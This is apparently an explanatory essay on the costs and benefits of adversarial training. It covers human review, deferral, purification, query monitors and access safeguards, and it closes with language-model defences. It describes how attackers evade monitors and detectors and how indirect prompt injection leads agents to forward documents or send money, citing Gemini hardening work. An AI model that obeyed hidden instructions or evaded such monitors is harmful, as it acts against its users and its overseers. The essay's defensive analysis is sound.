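The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

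## Can human reviewers make up for a less accurate model?

Human reviewers can correct some of a hardened model's extra mistakes, but only the ones that reach them, and checking those can take a lot of time. If hardening lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 90% in a hypothetical service that classifies 100,000 inputs a day, the service would make 10,000 errors a day instead of 5,000. If the 5,000 extra errors were all false alarms and each took two minutes to check, reviewing them would take about 167 hours a day, or full-time work for 21 people.

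If the extra errors are misses, such as malware that the model labels harmless, reviewers don't see them because misses raise no alarm. Finding them would take more than 400 reviewers, who would have to check nearly everything the model accepts. A random audit can estimate the number of misses, but it corrects only the few it samples.

Reviewers who check only the inputs a model flags can correct the extra false alarms that adversarial training causes, but not the extra misses. They would also catch almost none of the attacks that adversarial training prevents, because a successful attack usually makes the model miss something it should have flagged.

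### The break-even rule with reviewers

Let h be the share of the extra ordinary errors that reviewers catch in time, and g the share of successful attacks they catch, counting only attacks that hardening would have stopped. Hardening is then worthwhile if

p / (1 − p) × cost ratio × ΔR × (1 − g) > ΔA × (1 − h)

Compared with the rule without reviewers, the break-even odds, p / (1 − p), change by a factor of

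(1 − h) / (1 − g)

If reviewers catch 80% of the extra ordinary errors and 20% of the attacks, the factor is 0.2 / 0.8, so hardening becomes worthwhile at a quarter of the previous odds. If they catch 20% of the errors and 80% of the attacks, hardening is worthwhile only at four times the previous odds. The table applies this calculation to the leading CIFAR-10 model and the 99.50% baseline.

| Extra ordinary errors caught (h) | Attacks caught (g) | Factor | Break-even attack rate, equal costs | Break-even attack rate, cost ratio 10 |
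|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 7.3% | 0.78% |
| 80% | 0% | 0.2 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 1.9% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 7.3% | 0.78% |
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 24% | 3.1% |

So good reviewers are a reason to use adversarial training only if they catch the model's ordinary errors better than they catch attacks.

If reviewers catch both kinds of error equally well, the break-even rate before training costs stays the same, but fewer errors get through, so the cost of training is harder to earn back. In the earlier example, an extra training cost of $70,000 spread over a million inputs raised the leader's break-even rate to 16%. If reviewers also catch 80% of both kinds of error, the rate rises to 51%.

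Review also costs money. Suppose a two-minute check costs $1, an ordinary error costs $5, and the reviewer misses one ordinary error in five. Each extra error then costs $2 on average, $1 for the check and $1 for the chance that the reviewer misses it. With g at 20%, the break-even odds fall to half their previous level, not to a quarter as they would if review were free. If an ordinary error costs less than $1.25, checking for it costs more than it saves.

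The number of reviewers matters as much as their skill. Suppose the service already employs 21 people, who check all 5,000 of the standard model's false alarms and correct 4,000. After hardening there are 10,000 false alarms, but the same staff still get through 5,000 and correct 4,000. The uncorrected errors rise from 1,000 to 6,000, so h is zero, however good the reviewers are. A company that expects its reviewers to absorb the lost accuracy has to hire more of them or already have some with time to spare. (Reviewers also have to check the correct alarms, which this leaves out.)

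### How a model passes cases to people

A model can also refer an input to a human reviewer before making a mistake. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can withhold a prediction and distinguishes two reasons for doing so. Ambiguity rejection applies when the input lies in a region where the model can't reliably tell the classes apart, and novelty rejection applies when the input is too unlike the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken or someone has crafted the input to mislead the model.

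Chow (1970) gives the classic rule for ambiguous cases. If an error has a loss of 1 and passing a case to a person has a loss of c, the model should answer when the probability q it assigns to its best answer is above 1 − c, and pass the case on when q is below that. This is because answering has an expected loss of 1 − q.

If a check costs $1 and an error costs $5, the cost ratio c is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. A model that is 90% sure should answer, because its expected error cost is only $0.50. At 70% the expected error cost is $1.50, so it should pass the case to a reviewer. If the reviewer is also wrong one time in ten, a review costs $1.50 on average and the threshold drops to 0.7. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need the exact probability, because the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. This makes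 the rule easier for the developer to apply, but it also means an attacker only has to push the model's confidence in a wrong answer past the threshold.

Chow's rule assumes reviewers are equally accurate on every case. Learning to defer instead trains a second model, a router, to send each case to the original model or the reviewers, whichever is likely to cost less. Say a moderation model is 70% sure about two posts, one in English and one in Turkish, and its reviewers are right about 95% of English posts and 60% of Turkish ones. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would send both posts to the reviewers. At the same prices, and counting mistakes, a review costs $1.25 on average for the English post and $3 for the Turkish one, compared with $1.50 if the model answers. The router should send only the English post to the reviewers.

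But attackers can target the router as well. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do it. An untargeted attack alters an input slightly so that it goes to the wrong decision-maker. A targeted attack sends it to a particular one, for example a specialist who is paid per case and shares the fee with the attacker. Attackers could also overload the experts. If the 21 reviewers in the example can check 5,000 cases a day, making 5,000 harmless inputs look doubtful would take up their whole day.

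Montreuil and colleagues respond by training the router against worst-case changes to its inputs, which is itself a form of adversarial training. A developer who chose deferral to avoid hardening the classifier may have to harden the router instead. Deferral also has risks without an attacker, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists over-reliance on imperfect experts, uneven errors across groups of people, and confusion about who is accountable.

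### Confidence under attack

A confidence threshold works if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, but attackers can search for inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that even the weakest attack in its experiments produced many adversarial examples that reached a confidence of 0.99.

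Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, tried to restore the link between confidence and correctness. Ordinary adversarial training rewards confident correct answers on attacked images, while theirs teaches the network to be unsure about them:

1. Leave half of each training batch unaltered and attack the other half, looking for the change that makes the network most confident in a wrong class.
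2. Give each attacked image a blurred label, a mixture of the correct class and an even spread over all classes. The larger the change, the more even the label. At a tenth of the perturbation budget, the correct class still gets about 35% of the weight in this mixture. At half the budget it gets 0.1%, and at the full budget the label is completely even.
3. After training, choose a confidence threshold that keeps 99% of the ordinary images the network classifies correctly, and reject every image below it.

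The researchers gave every model the same kind of threshold, then attacked each model with methods designed to maximise confidence. The table shows the share of wrong answers among the CIFAR-10 images that each model accepted.

| Model | No attack | Attack used in training | Pixel changes twice as large | Limit on the total change | Any change to a few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.7% |
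| Ordinary adversarial training | 18.3% | 59.9% | 90.3% | 98.3% | 72.3% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 23.0% |

A threshold does not help the standard model against most of these attacks. Confidence-calibrated training is somewhat worse than ordinary adversarial training against the attack used to train both, but much better against two kinds of attack that neither was trained on. It also appears to lose no clean accuracy, since it makes fewer errors than the standard model on the images it accepts.

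Part of that accuracy comes from passing more images to people. Without a threshold, the calibrated model gets 10.1% of ordinary images wrong and the standard one 8.3%. Based on these figures and the ones in the table, the calibrated model must reject about 4.6% of ordinary images, compared with about 2.0% for the standard model. A service with 100,000 inputs a day would need about 2,650 more checks a day, or work for 11 more reviewers. In return, about 860 fewer ordinary errors would get through each day, in addition to the protection against attacks.

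The protection figures warrant caution. On SVHN, the house-number photographs, the best single attack fooled the calibrated model on 23.6% of accepted images, but all attacks and restarts combined fooled it on 39.1%. A developer who tested with one attack would overrate the model, much as the first tests of logit pairing overrated that method. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) also objects that the training adjusts the confidence in the true class, which is unknown in deployment, where the model can only report its highest confidence. When the model's answer is wrong, these two confidences may be largely unrelated.

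### How well people correct a wrong answer

Applying the rule requires values for h and g. Most of the good evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have given doctors deliberately wrong advice or studied cases that a model got wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

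| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, but didn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures don't carry over directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. The system was also wrong on 30% of the later images, and radiologists would presumably learn to distrust a real system that was wrong that often.

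A pilot study published in July 2026 used real mistakes made by a commercial AI system. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On cancers the system had missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. On healthy cases it had wrongly flagged, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, so the wrong prompts did not make them call back more healthy women.

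These results can stand in for h and g if the extra ordinary errors are false alarms and attackers hide cancers. With AI on the screen, h and g were both about 0.39, so review doesn't change the break-even rate. When the readers worked alone, h was 0.21 and g was 0.71, which multiplies the break-even odds by 2.7 and counts against hardening. There were only 14 cases of each kind, and none had been attacked. Still, invisible pixel changes that hide a cancer from the model shouldn't make it harder for a person to see.

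This suggests that how a clinic arranges the work matters a lot. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three arrangements: the AI can replace one of the two radiologists who read each scan, sort scans by risk before a person reads them, or advise the radiologist during the reading. If the remaining radiologist judges the scan without seeing the AI's answer, an attack on the AI can't affect that judgement. But the clinic then pays for a full human reading of every scan, and it still needs a rule for cases where the radiologist and the AI disagree.

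Doctors who check language models sometimes show the same weakness. In a randomised trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. Those who received advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received advice without them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a subtler failure among trainee radiologists. In 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly while the AI's risk estimate was wrong, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate. A company that measured only whether reviewers recognised the right answer would overstate how well they prevent the model's errors from affecting decisions.

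Review worked better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), a randomised trial of a medical language model called AMIE. General cardiologists reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations. They usually spotted these, and doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. The hallucinations were not designed to be believable, and the cardiologists often described them as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex.

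### Attacks that people can also see

Some attackers change what the picture shows. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used image generators to insert cancers into healthy mammograms and remove them from mammograms that showed cancer. The altered images fooled a diagnostic model on 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly.

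Five breast-imaging radiologists then tried to tell which of 436 images were genuine and which were fake, with half of each. They identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes, or 46% on average, and recognised 83% of the genuine images. The researchers next showed them 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side and tested them again on new ones. On average, the radiologists then identified 49% of the fakes and 78% of the genuine images. Two got better at spotting fakes, but the least experienced reader's detection rate fell from 44% to 27%.

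Half the images in the test were fake, far more than any clinic should expect. If one scan in 1,000 were fake and the readers performed as they did in the first test, they would question about 370 genuine scans for every fake they found.

These numbers aren't a good estimate of g for the decision about adversarial training. Training against small pixel changes would probably do little against an image with a whole tumour added, so such attacks contribute little to ΔR. Zhou and colleagues think experts may catch attacks with invisible noise more easily, because the model's answer doesn't match what the image plainly shows. This holds only if the expert has time to look. Carlini and colleagues note that people who see an image only briefly appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

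### Rare attacks in a long queue

People also miss things simply because they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic experiment, in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Searchers told targets from other objects about equally well at both rates, but they needed more evidence to report a target when targets were rare.

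Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of attacks and wrongly reports 7% of harmless inputs. Under the usual statistical model of such decisions, the same reviewer could apply a stricter standard for reporting, and would then miss 30% of attacks and wrongly report only 0.8% of harmless inputs. If there are a thousand harmless inputs for every attack, the stricter standard avoids many false reports, but it also lets through more than four times as many attacks.

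Professional searchers did not do reliably better than novices. Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies exaggerate the effect, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Immediate feedback after every picture made searchers more reluctant to report a target, so laboratory studies may overstate the problem for reviewers who rarely learn whether they were right. But most experiments used target rates of 2% to 5%, and attacks may well be rarer.

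Hardening can make reviewers less accurate by adding false alarms to their queue. If the invented service receives 1,000 genuine threats a day and its standard model raises 5,000 false alarms, one alarm in six is real. With 10,000 false alarms, it is one in eleven. Analysts who find that most alerts are false start closing them after a glance, which security teams call alert fatigue. The extra false alarms therefore take time to check and also lead reviewers to dismiss threats that the model has correctly flagged. The formula above doesn't include these missed threats. If reviewers wrongly close 10% of real alarms after hardening instead of 5%, the service misses another 50 threats a day, and a company should subtract them from whatever hardening gains.

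*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes reviewers' reluctance to report rare targets as hard to change, and reports that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. Caruso and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets for a while afterwards. In a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too willing to report cancer.

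A company can measure h and g for its own reviewers by mixing known errors and known attacks into their work. The planted attacks should be about as rare as real ones, or the reviewers will look better than they are. At one attack per 1,000 inputs and two minutes a check, planting 50 attacks takes about 1,700 hours of reviewing, so most companies will have to plant attacks more often and accept an optimistic estimate of g.

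### Four settings compared

Whether review is feasible depends mostly on the number of cases and how long a person needs for each. The volumes and checking times in the table are assumptions chosen to show the scale. In each row, hardening lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point, and people check every extra error.

| Setting | Inputs | Extra errors | Time per check | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
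| Radiology, one hospital | 200 scans a day | 2 | 30 seconds | 1 minute a day |
| Malware analysis, one app store | 10,000 apps a day | 100 | 30 minutes | 50 hours a day |
| Content moderation, one large platform | 10 million posts a day | 100,000 | 30 seconds | 830 hours a day |
| Driving, one car | 36,000 images an hour | 360 | None available | Not possible |

In radiology, review adds little work because doctors read the scans anyway. Readers in the July 2026 study spent 25 seconds on a case with no AI prompts and 34 seconds on a case with four or more, so extra false alarms slow them down a little. It is less certain that they will disagree with the model when it is wrong. A doctor can see a tumour that pixel noise hides from the model, so g may be at least as high as h. If it is, review gives the hospital no additional reason to harden the model.

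Malware analysts can run a suspicious program, so they should correct most false alarms if they have enough time. Disguised malware that the detector accepts never reaches them. With h near 0.8 and g near zero, hardening is worthwhile at about a fifth of the usual odds of attack, provided that the store can staff the 50 hours of review, which would take six or seven more analysts.

A moderation platform would need more than 100 additional reviewers to make up for losing one point of clean accuracy, but its users can find some of the errors. People whose posts it wrongly removes can appeal, which raises h. Someone who has slipped a forbidden advert past the filter won't complain, but other users may report it, so g isn't zero either. A platform that already handles appeals and user reports could estimate h and g from its records, at least for the errors that somebody noticed.

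A driver supervising a car has no queue to work through but has almost no time to react. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to notice a mistake and take over travels 56 metres in that time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that drivers are also less likely to notice hazards when hazards are rare, and a car that nearly always drives well exposes its driver to very few. Both h and g are therefore low. The developer has to compare the two models almost as if the car had no driver, and count nearly all the harm that hardened cars did in simulation on ordinary roads.

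## Could a cheaper safeguard remove the risk?

A company can also change the system around the model, so that fewer attacks reach it or a fooled model does less damage. Raff and colleagues argue that most firms should do this before they consider hardening the model. They admit that such measures can annoy users and create work for engineers, but think a firm can be more certain of their effect than of a robust model's.

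Hardening is worthwhile when p / (1 − p) × cost ratio × ΔR is greater than ΔA, the clean accuracy that hardening would lose. A safeguard outside the model can lower any term on the left without changing ΔA, so an effective safeguard weakens the case for hardening.

### What each measure lowers

Identity checks and fees lower the attack rate. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a cryptographic key before the model answers, which adds the cost of getting one to the cost of an attack. The deterrent depends on how many attacks one identity allows. If an account costs $12 to set up and a successful attack earns $10, a single attack loses money, but 100 attacks from the same account cost only 12 cents each. A fee on every prediction makes each additional attack cost money, but honest users pay it too.

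Limiting queries lowers the success rate of attacks on the standard model, which lowers ΔR. Only two of the eleven black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared need fewer than 100 inputs, so a limit of 100 per person would defeat most of the others. But an attacker with ten accounts gets 1,000 inputs, so the limit needs an identity check. The service can also reveal less in each answer. For face recognition, Raff and colleagues propose returning only "match" or "no match". They also suggest watching for unusual customers, such as someone who seems to live in France but queries a translation service in many language pairs, none of which includes French.

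Hand-written rules can reduce the loss from a successful attack. The lender whose model could approve up to $50,000 had a cost ratio of 106. If a rule caps every first online loan at $10,000, whatever the model recommends, the ratio falls to 21 and the break-even attack rate rises from 0.016% to 0.08%. But the cap turns away honest applicants who need $20,000. Raff and colleagues think people can check such rules more easily than a network, because a rule's writer can reason through how someone might get around it.

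A second means of verification also lowers the average cost of a fooled model, because fooling the model is no longer enough to get in. For the Chinese tax office that criminals deceived with deepfakes, Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or, better, a cryptographic key that people collect in person. For the face-recognition door, a break-in cost $20,000 and a false rejection $2. If an intruder also needs a PIN and only one in twenty knows one, a fooled camera costs $1,000 on average, and the cost ratio drops from 10,000 to 500.

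Frequent retraining limits how long an attacker can reuse a trick. If tricks turn up at random times and stop working at the next retraining, they last six months on average with yearly retraining and about six weeks with quarterly retraining. Raff and colleagues call even the quarterly schedule a slow way to make attacks expire. Some tricks may also keep working after a model is retrained on much the same data. Crawford and colleagues found that many altered images also fool newly trained copies of the same network, because they exploit features of the data.

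### A tenfold cut in the attack rate

Suppose a service handles 990,000 ordinary inputs and 10,000 attacks a month, so 1% of its inputs are attacks. As in Raff and colleagues' example, its standard model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs and fails on every attack. A hardened model would be 94.5% accurate on both. If all errors are equally bad, hardening is worthwhile when attacks make up more than 0.5 / 95, or 0.53%, of inputs, so the service should harden the model. Now suppose the service starts asking for a credit card at sign-up, and this stops nine in ten attacks.

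| | Attacks per month | Errors, standard model | Errors, hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No card check | 10,000 | 59,500 | 55,000 |
| Card check | 1,000 | 50,500 | 54,505 |

With the card check, the attack rate is about 0.1%, and the standard model is the better choice. The service makes 4,500 fewer errors a month than it would by hardening the model without a card check. At $1 an error, the check is worthwhile if it costs less than $4,500 a month. If the service has 9,900 customers and the check drives away one in 200, each worth $100 a month, the service loses $4,950 a month and should have hardened the model instead.

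The result also depends on how much an error caused by an attacker costs relative to an ordinary one. If it costs ten times as much, the break-even rate falls to 0.053%, and the service should harden the model even with the card check in place. In general, cutting the attack rate tenfold changes the decision only if the original rate was between one and about ten times the break-even rate.

### Detecting attacked inputs

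Instead of keeping attackers out, a company can add software that recognises attacked inputs and rejects them. Rejecting a doctored picture of a cat sounds easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the difference is small. Anyone who has a detector that copes with all changes up to a budget ε can build a classifier that copes with all changes up to ε/2:

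1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, use its answer.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that one.

On images the detector can protect, the search always finds an input the detector accepts, because the original image is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the attacked one. Every input the search can reach is also within ε/2 of the attacked image, and so within ε of the original. Within that distance, the detector either rejects an input or classifies it correctly, so any accepted input the search finds gives the right answer.

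The search would take far too long on a real network to be a usable defence, but Tramèr uses it to test other people's claims. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% against a total change of up to 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier had 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed, and other researchers had already broken several of them. Most of the developers had tried only fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector.

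The tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy carries over too. In the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy against changes of up to 0.06. By Tramèr's theorem, a detector with 99% clean accuracy can't do better than 19% against changes of up to 0.12. (Tramèr's text halves the budget at this point, but the theorem requires doubling it.)

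Tramèr counts rejecting an ordinary input as an error, which may be too strict for a business. Another detector in the survey wrongly rejected up to 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and missed up to 19% of attacked ones. If a false rejection is as bad as an error and the standard model fails on every attack, this detector breaks even when about 20% of inputs are attacks. If a false rejection only makes the customer take another photo, and that is a tenth as bad as an error, the break-even rate falls to 2.4%. Both break-even rates are probably too low, because Tramèr expects a stronger attack to break this detector.

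### Purifying inputs

Purification tries to clean an input before it reaches the classifier. The usual tool is a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The defender adds random noise to the image, which masks the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. The classifier needs no retraining.

More noise removes more of the attack but also more of the picture. *ADBM* (2024) reports that clean accuracy fell steadily and robustness rose as the noise increased. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) gives figures for one purifier on ImageNet, where the gain eventually stopped:

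| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% |

If errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally harmful, going from 0.2 to 0.3 is worthwhile when more than about 13% of inputs are attacks. Going on to 0.4 makes the model worse on both clean and attacked inputs.

Early tests made purification look much stronger than it is. A proper attack requires gradients through the whole chain of noisy steps, which takes so much memory that researchers used approximations. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computes exact gradients by saving the intermediate images and recomputing one step at a time. Under this attack, a well-known purifier had a robust accuracy of 45.69% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 70.64% its developers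 had reported. Its clean accuracy was 89%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes concerns that the randomness in purification hides the gradients without making the model robust.

The classifier behind this purifier was a WideResNet-28-10, for which Bunzel gives 96.00% clean accuracy after ordinary training. If it fails on every attacked image without purification and all errors are equally harmful, the break-even attack rate is 9.0% with the developers' figures and 13.3% with those of Du and colleagues. Du and colleagues also averaged the classifier's answers over 50 purified versions of each image. This raised clean accuracy to 93.33% and lowered robust accuracy to 42.75%, for a break-even rate of 5.9%. The hardened WideResNet-28-10 on the RobustBench list has 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy and breaks even at 12.5%. The two sets of tests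 used different attacks, but if their results are comparable, purification with averaging is better than the hardened classifier until attacks reach 25% of inputs, or 3.2% if an error caused by an attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one. Averaging requires 50 runs of an image generator for every prediction.

Simple ways to clean an input have done badly once the attacker knew about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that look at web pages. JPEG compression lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points. Accuracy on attacked pages was 40.0%, but only 8.3% when the attacker knew that the agent compressed its images. Adding noise lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points, and accuracy on attacked pages fell from 39.6% to 12.1% when the attacker knew about the noise. If an undefended agent fails on every attacked page, the break-even rate for compression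 rises from 7% to about 27% when the attacker knows about it. The test had only 60 pages, so these figures are rough.

### Monitoring sequences of queries

An attacker without the model's weights usually sends many nearly identical inputs to learn which changes bring the model closer to a mistake. To detect this, a query monitor stores recent queries and flags a new one that is too similar to an old one. Blacklight, a monitor for image classifiers, rounds the pixel values coarsely, turns each small stretch of the image into a short code and counts how many codes two images share. It compares images from all users, so spreading the queries over many accounts doesn't help the attacker.

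But a monitor that flags similar images will also flag some ordinary users, who sometimes send similar pictures too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves upper limits on the share of attack queries a monitor can catch at a given rate of false alarms. The limit falls when the attacker makes the queries less similar to one another, because the monitor can then catch them only by loosening its definition of "similar", which flags more innocent images. In tests of Blacklight and another monitor on random samples of up to a million images, catching more attacks always meant more false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) adds that attackers can adjust how much they change the image between queries to stay just outside the monitor's similarity threshold.

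Results on malware look better. *MalProtect* (2023) reports that attackers who could query malware detectors evaded them more than 70% of the time on average. With earlier monitors, they still succeeded more than 60% of the time in most cases. The paper's own monitor kept the peak evasion rate at about 18%.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker and the monitor learn from each other. The monitor represents each image as a point and treats a query as part of an attack if its point lies close to that of the last flagged query. It then returns the model's second choice instead of refusing, so the attacker doesn't learn that it was detected. The monitors were trained on a stream in which half of all queries were attacks, and later tested with no attacks. The ranges cover four monitors on CIFAR-10.

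| Model | Clean accuracy, no monitor | Monitor, half of queries are attacks | Monitor, no attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.69% | 91.4–91.6% | 90.5–91.0% |
| Hardened | 87.76% | 87.5–87.7% | 86.7–87.1% |

The monitor lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points in the middle column and by 0.7 to 1.2 in the last. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the change in the attack rate and note that an operator can retrain the monitor for a different rate. Few services receive attacks half the time, so the last column is the better guide for most developers.

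Without a monitor, attackers who tuned their methods and could send 5,000 queries always succeeded against both the standard and the hardened model. This is a harsh test of hardening because attacks could change the image by a total of up to 3, while the usual pixel budget of 8 allows at most about 1.7. When the attackers adapted to a fixed monitor, one type of attack succeeded 30% of the time against the standard model and the other type 2%. With the hardened model behind the monitor, the rates were 9% and 1%.

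Each attack here takes thousands of queries, so the relevant rate is attacks per ordinary query. Measured without attacks, these monitors add 78 to 121 errors per 10,000 ordinary queries. They stop 70% to 98% of attacks on the standard model. They break even at one attack per 80 to 90 ordinary queries if a successful attack is as bad as an ordinary error, and at one per 80,000 to 90,000 if it is 1,000 times as bad. Hardening alone lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points and stopped none of these attacks.

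A monitor can't detect an attack that someone prepared on a copy of the model and sent only once. It may also miss unfamiliar query patterns. One monitor trained on a single attack let a different attack succeed half the time. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore recommend using monitoring alongside hardening.

### The case against relying on safeguards

Safeguards can take up a lot of users' time, which never appears in the company's accounts. If a service with 100,000 inputs a day adds a 20-second identity check to each, its users spend about 556 hours a day on the checks. That is more than three times the 167 hours that reviewers needed to check a hardened model's extra false alarms. Raff and colleagues recommend these safeguards without estimating how far any of them would cut the attack rate, so a company has to measure this itself, for example by auditing predictions before and after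 adding a safeguard.

Most of these measures also assume that the company controls access to the model. A model shipped inside a product runs on the customer's computer, where an attacker can query it without an account, a rate limit or monitoring. Cylance was in this position, and its options were to change the model or to ship updates faster than attackers could find new strings.

The strongest objection to an access check is that it gives no protection against anyone who passes it. Someone with a stolen credit card faces the same standard model, which fails on nearly every attack from a person who knows its weights. Those who get through are also likely to be the most capable. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attackers would each take $50 and the other 100 would each take $2,000. A check that stops only the 900 cuts the attack rate by 90% but the losses by just 18%, from $245,000 to $200,000. A company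 that lowers p in its calculation and leaves the cost of an attack unchanged will think it is much safer than it is.

Hardening alone has a similar weakness. An attacker with ten independent attempts gets past even the leading CIFAR-10 model about 95% of the time. Limiting attempts makes the hardened model more useful, and the model gives some protection against attackers who pass the identity check.

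### When Raff and colleagues recommend a robust model

In their case studies, Raff and colleagues find robust models most useful for products that attackers can take apart, such as Cylance's, and after a theft of data or code. They treat hardening a model after a theft as a second line of defence, because better basic security would have prevented the theft.

Raff and colleagues also recommend that the organisations they expect attackers to target most (banks, governments and their suppliers, and companies that supply models for other firms' products) plan for robustness even if nothing has gone wrong yet. They advise even these organisations to list their models and the plausible attacks on each, harden only the models at highest risk, and keep changing the surrounding process where that is cheaper. They also say that a defence built on knowledge of the specific problem can be much more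 robust than a general one, at lower cost. For example, a malware detector whose suspicion score can only rise as a file gets longer can't be fooled by appending harmless text, though it may raise more false alarms on large, innocent programs.

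## How do developers of language models make the choice?

Developers of language models use adversarial training as one of several defenses. They also put separate filters around the model, and give some customers fewer filters than others. They publish much more informative figures for the filters than for the training, so outsiders can seldom tell whether the training alone is worth the loss in clean accuracy.

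The break-even rule still applies, but its quantities change. The main drawback of protection is over-refusal, where the system turns down harmless requests. Protection may also worsen results on ordinary tasks, raise computing bills or slow down answers. To show the benefit, developers usually publish the attack success rate, which is one minus robust accuracy. No perturbation budget limits the attacker, who can write anything.

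Attacks are common because they cost almost nothing to try. Google DeepMind's researchers needed less than $10 to build a highly successful attack on an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that clicks and types for the user, several people posted working attacks on social media, according to Fortune (2025).

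The harm from a successful attack varies far more than the effort an attack takes. A chatbot that writes something rude embarrasses its developer, while an agent that obeys a stranger can forward tax documents or send money. In the most serious cases, developers worry about a model helping someone with little training make a chemical weapon. A single cost ratio for the whole model would mean little, so developers decide separately for each kind of request.

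### Two kinds of attacker

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the developer prohibits. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads it follows them instead of the user's. Shi and colleagues explain that current models don't reliably separate instructions they should trust from data they shouldn't.

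Defending against jailbreaks tends to affect legitimate users more than defending against prompt injection does. To refuse a jailbreak, a model has to guess the user's purpose. A chemistry student and a would-be poisoner may ask nearly the same question, so a model that refuses more poisoners will probably refuse more students too. In contrast, an agent should rarely follow instructions in a stranger's email, so it can ignore them and still finish the user's task. One exception is when a user asks the agent to do whatever their boss's last message says.

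### Training against hidden instructions

Adversarial training of a language model keeps the scheme of Mądry and colleagues: find inputs that fool the model, then train it to respond correctly to them. But text has no pixels to nudge, which makes the search slower, and the correct output is a whole response instead of a label. Shi and colleagues hardened Gemini 2.5 roughly as follows:

1. Write a large set of realistic conversations in which the assistant uses a tool, such as email, and has seen something private.
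2. Run automated attacks on these conversations and keep the hidden instructions that work.
3. Generate new responses to the same inputs with a warning added, and keep those that do what the user asked and ignore the hidden instruction.
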